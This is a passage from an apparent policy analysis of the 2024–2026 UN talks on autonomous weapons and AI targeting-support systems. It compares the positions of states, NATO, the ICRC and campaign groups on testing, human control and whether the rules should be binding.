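The older UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions need consensus, so any one of these countries can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks.

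Lavender and Maven fall outside this description because a person has to act before anyone fires. They would still fall outside it if an officer approved sixty targets at ten seconds each. At the final session in September 2026, the group's chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, according to a United Nations transcript, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on what engineers designed the system for. If a force connected target-nomination software to armed drones that could strike without approval, the combination would presumably count as an autonomous weapon, even if the software's makers had intended it as a planning aid.

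The GGE on LAWS draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. States should also give users understandable displays, reduce automation bias as far as possible, and test the weapons, including in realistic simulations.

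Several of these measures would suit decision support with little change. For example, a limit on the number of engagements could become a limit on how many nominations a team may approve in a day. But the diplomats' mandate was for autonomous weapons. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the long focus on autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI that might be more influential.

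The dispute most relevant to testers was over the draft's language on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recounts that, at a meeting in January 2026, some participants complained that the draft left out wording on these qualities that the group had agreed earlier. The wording had been restored by August. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) linked these qualities to the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks, because a commander must be able to predict a weapon's effects in order to limit them. Mexico's delegate welcomed most of the restored wording as a foundation for human control and accountability, according to a United Nations transcript.

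The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, without the four words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the group also deleted references to design, development and ethical considerations, and blames changes demanded by a few states, including Russia and the United States. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But a state cannot easily show that it controls a weapon if it does not know how reliably the weapon works, so the deletion removes the part of the text that testers could have used most directly.

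Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the United Nations meeting that it agreed to the report only on the understanding that the references to human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. It also understood the word "must", including where the report covers legal reviews, to refer only to duties states already have. If other states read the report the same way, the stronger wording will change little.

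By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, including 70 parties to the convention, or about 55 per cent of its members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the convention's review conference in November start such negotiations, but they failed. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing itself to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a negotiating mandate to American and Russian opposition. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

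### The United Kingdom, NATO, Australia and China

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, including targeting tools that are not weapons, so its scope is wider than that of Directive 3000.09. It requires teams to assess risks, test systems and assign responsibility for them, but it is departmental policy, which ministers can change.

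At the UN, Britain praised the September report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records. It did not call for treaty negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises Britain for staying out of an earlier joint statement in favour of negotiations, although British diplomats had repeatedly called the convention their preferred forum. (Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty provision.)

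NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Callahan lists its six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to decision support as well as weapons. NATO also wants its members' systems to go through a framework of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The strategy is a political commitment, and each member decides how to carry it out.

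Three of the four words missing from the UN report are in NATO's list, and the United States belongs to NATO. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, since officials may be willing to promise reliability as a goal but not to accept a text that could become a treaty, under which a court or a rival could fault them for falling short. The comparison suggests that the dispute in Geneva was more about who may hold a state to reliability than about whether reliability matters.

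Australia has joined Additional Protocol I and carries out weapons reviews. In 2019 it described its approach to the UN experts as a layered system of control that includes legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that its armed forces' AI must comply with humanitarian law. At the September session, Australia could accept the rest of the draft as written, according to the United Nations transcript. The layered approach makes sense for decision support, because a commander's limits on area and target type can prevent mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss. But several layers can fail together if each group assumes another has done the checking, as appears to have happened before the strike on Minab.

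China says it supports international rules, but the rules it has proposed are narrow and would not limit software that recommends targets. In a 2022 paper to the UN experts, it suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said have five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. This ban would restrict little, because few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody could stop. Other autonomous weapons would be acceptable if they were reliable and people could suspend them at any time. In September 2026 China told the United Nations meeting that it supported developing rules for new technology within the convention, through a mandate acceptable to all.

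### Humanitarian and campaign groups

Human Rights Watch has the most detailed position on decision support. Together with Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations it co-founded, it calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states guaranteed meaningful human control, including a speed and scale within "the cognitive capacities of users". States would also have to require systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch accepts that developers may improve systems in steps, but opposes testing them on real people in war.

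A force could meet that last demand by running new software in the background during peacetime surveillance, which the American test guide's advice on staged fielding would allow. The moratorium is harder to defend in Ukraine's case. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses decision-support systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. If Ukraine observed a moratorium and Russia ignored it, the result could be more Ukrainian deaths, including among civilians hit by Russian launchers. Human Rights Watch could reply that all states should stop together, but it cannot make them do so. Its conditions also include no error rate or minimum review time, so states could disagree indefinitely about when the moratorium should end.

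Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN experts in March, objects to a draft that would have required a new review of autonomous weapons only after changes with a "significant" impact. The campaign wanted to delete that word. The objection is a good one for machine learning, including in decision support, because a small retraining can change performance unpredictably, and testers may not know whether a change is significant until they have tested it. A short standard test after every update could show which updates need a full legal review.

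The campaign also warned that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way". This goes a little too far, because simulation can reveal serious faults in a complex system, even though it cannot show how the system will behave in conditions nobody thought to simulate.

The ICRC wants a binding agreement on autonomous weapons that goes beyond the September text. The agreement would ban weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The ICRC's proposals for decision support are less definite, though in 2024 it and the Geneva Academy published a report on an expert consultation about AI in military decision-making. The campaign group Article 36 also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing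 to start negotiations from a draft that didn't include one.

The table summarises these positions. Those of China, the ICRC and Article 36 are about autonomous weapons, while the others are at least partly about decision support.

| Body | Is testing before use required? | What must the person be able to do? | Should the rule be binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, under national policy | Take responsibility, with involvement suited to the context | Favours more UN talks; has not called for treaty negotiations |
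| NATO | Yes, under shared policy | Understand the system and switch it off | Political commitment only |
| Australia | Yes, through national reviews and tests | Apply the law within several layers of control | Accepted most of the UN draft, which left its legal status open |
| China | Weapons should be reliable, but no test is specified | Suspend the weapon at any time | Yes, for a narrow class of weapons |
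| ICRC | Yes, as part of compliance with existing law | Anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | Yes |
| Human Rights Watch | Yes, with a moratorium until safeguards exist | Deliberate with enough time and information | Yes for autonomous weapons; possibly new law for decision support |
| Stop Killer Robots | Yes, but simulation is not enough for complex systems | Exercise meaningful control at a manageable speed and scale | Yes |
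| Article 36 | Yes, through the UN draft it supports | Exercise appropriate judgement and control | Yes |

Almost everyone in the table accepts testing and some human role, so they disagree mainly about how exact the duties should be and who can enforce them. For decision support, the strictest demands come from organisations that do not operate the systems, while the armed forces using them still decide the details themselves.

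### Binding rules or national policy?

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to support the negotiation of a new protocol to the convention. One argument for common rules is that national policies differ, and Austria told the United Nations meeting that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. National policies are also easy to change. In the United States, for example, the Pentagon's board can waive most of the department's own testing rules but cannot waive an act of Congress. A treaty would similarly make it harder for a minister to set rules aside in a hurry, though a state can withdraw from a treaty.

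Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria's demand for legal clarity partly answers this position, because all sides can agree that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target and still disagree about whether that means testing the software first.

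Governments that prefer national policy can also argue that nobody could check compliance with a binding rule. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from outside whether an officer spent ten seconds or ten minutes on a target. To verify an error rate, they would need the software and the test data, and Türkiye has already ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. This obstacle is serious, but much of the law of war operates without inspectors. A binding rule would still give a force's own lawyers grounds to object and investigators a standard to apply after a strike.

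Both sides of the treaty debate can cite the record of Article 36. It has required states to review weapons since the 1970s, but fewer than one in eight of the states that accepted it are known to comply. The United States and Israel carry out reviews without having accepted it. This suggests that a capable and willing military matters more than a binding text. Supporters of a treaty can answer that Article 36 does not require states to publish or report their reviews, so some may take place in secret, and that a better treaty would require them to do so. Such a treaty would have to pass through the same consensus process that removed the word "reliability".

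States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A smaller group could agree on stricter rules, but the biggest military powers stayed out of both bans. Supporters say the mine ban still discouraged mine use well beyond its members. Yet in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on AI targeting would face similar pressure, probably sooner, because armed forces expect much more from the software than they did from mines.

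Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training to improve people's judgement, along with international efforts that could lead to binding norms, standards developed through practice, or both. For decision-support systems, shared practice will probably have to come first, because states have not begun to negotiate a treaty on these systems, and a duty to test would mean little without some agreement on what counts as a test.

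CIGI's article on human judgement in war proposes that states be clearer about how they test, validate and monitor these systems, and that they keep records outsiders could review. A state could publish how many cases it tests, whether outsiders grade the results, how long reviewers get for each target and who has the authority to withdraw a system, without revealing which launchers the software failed to find. Revealing those failures would be dangerous, because an enemy who learned that the software misses launchers under a certain kind of net would use that net.
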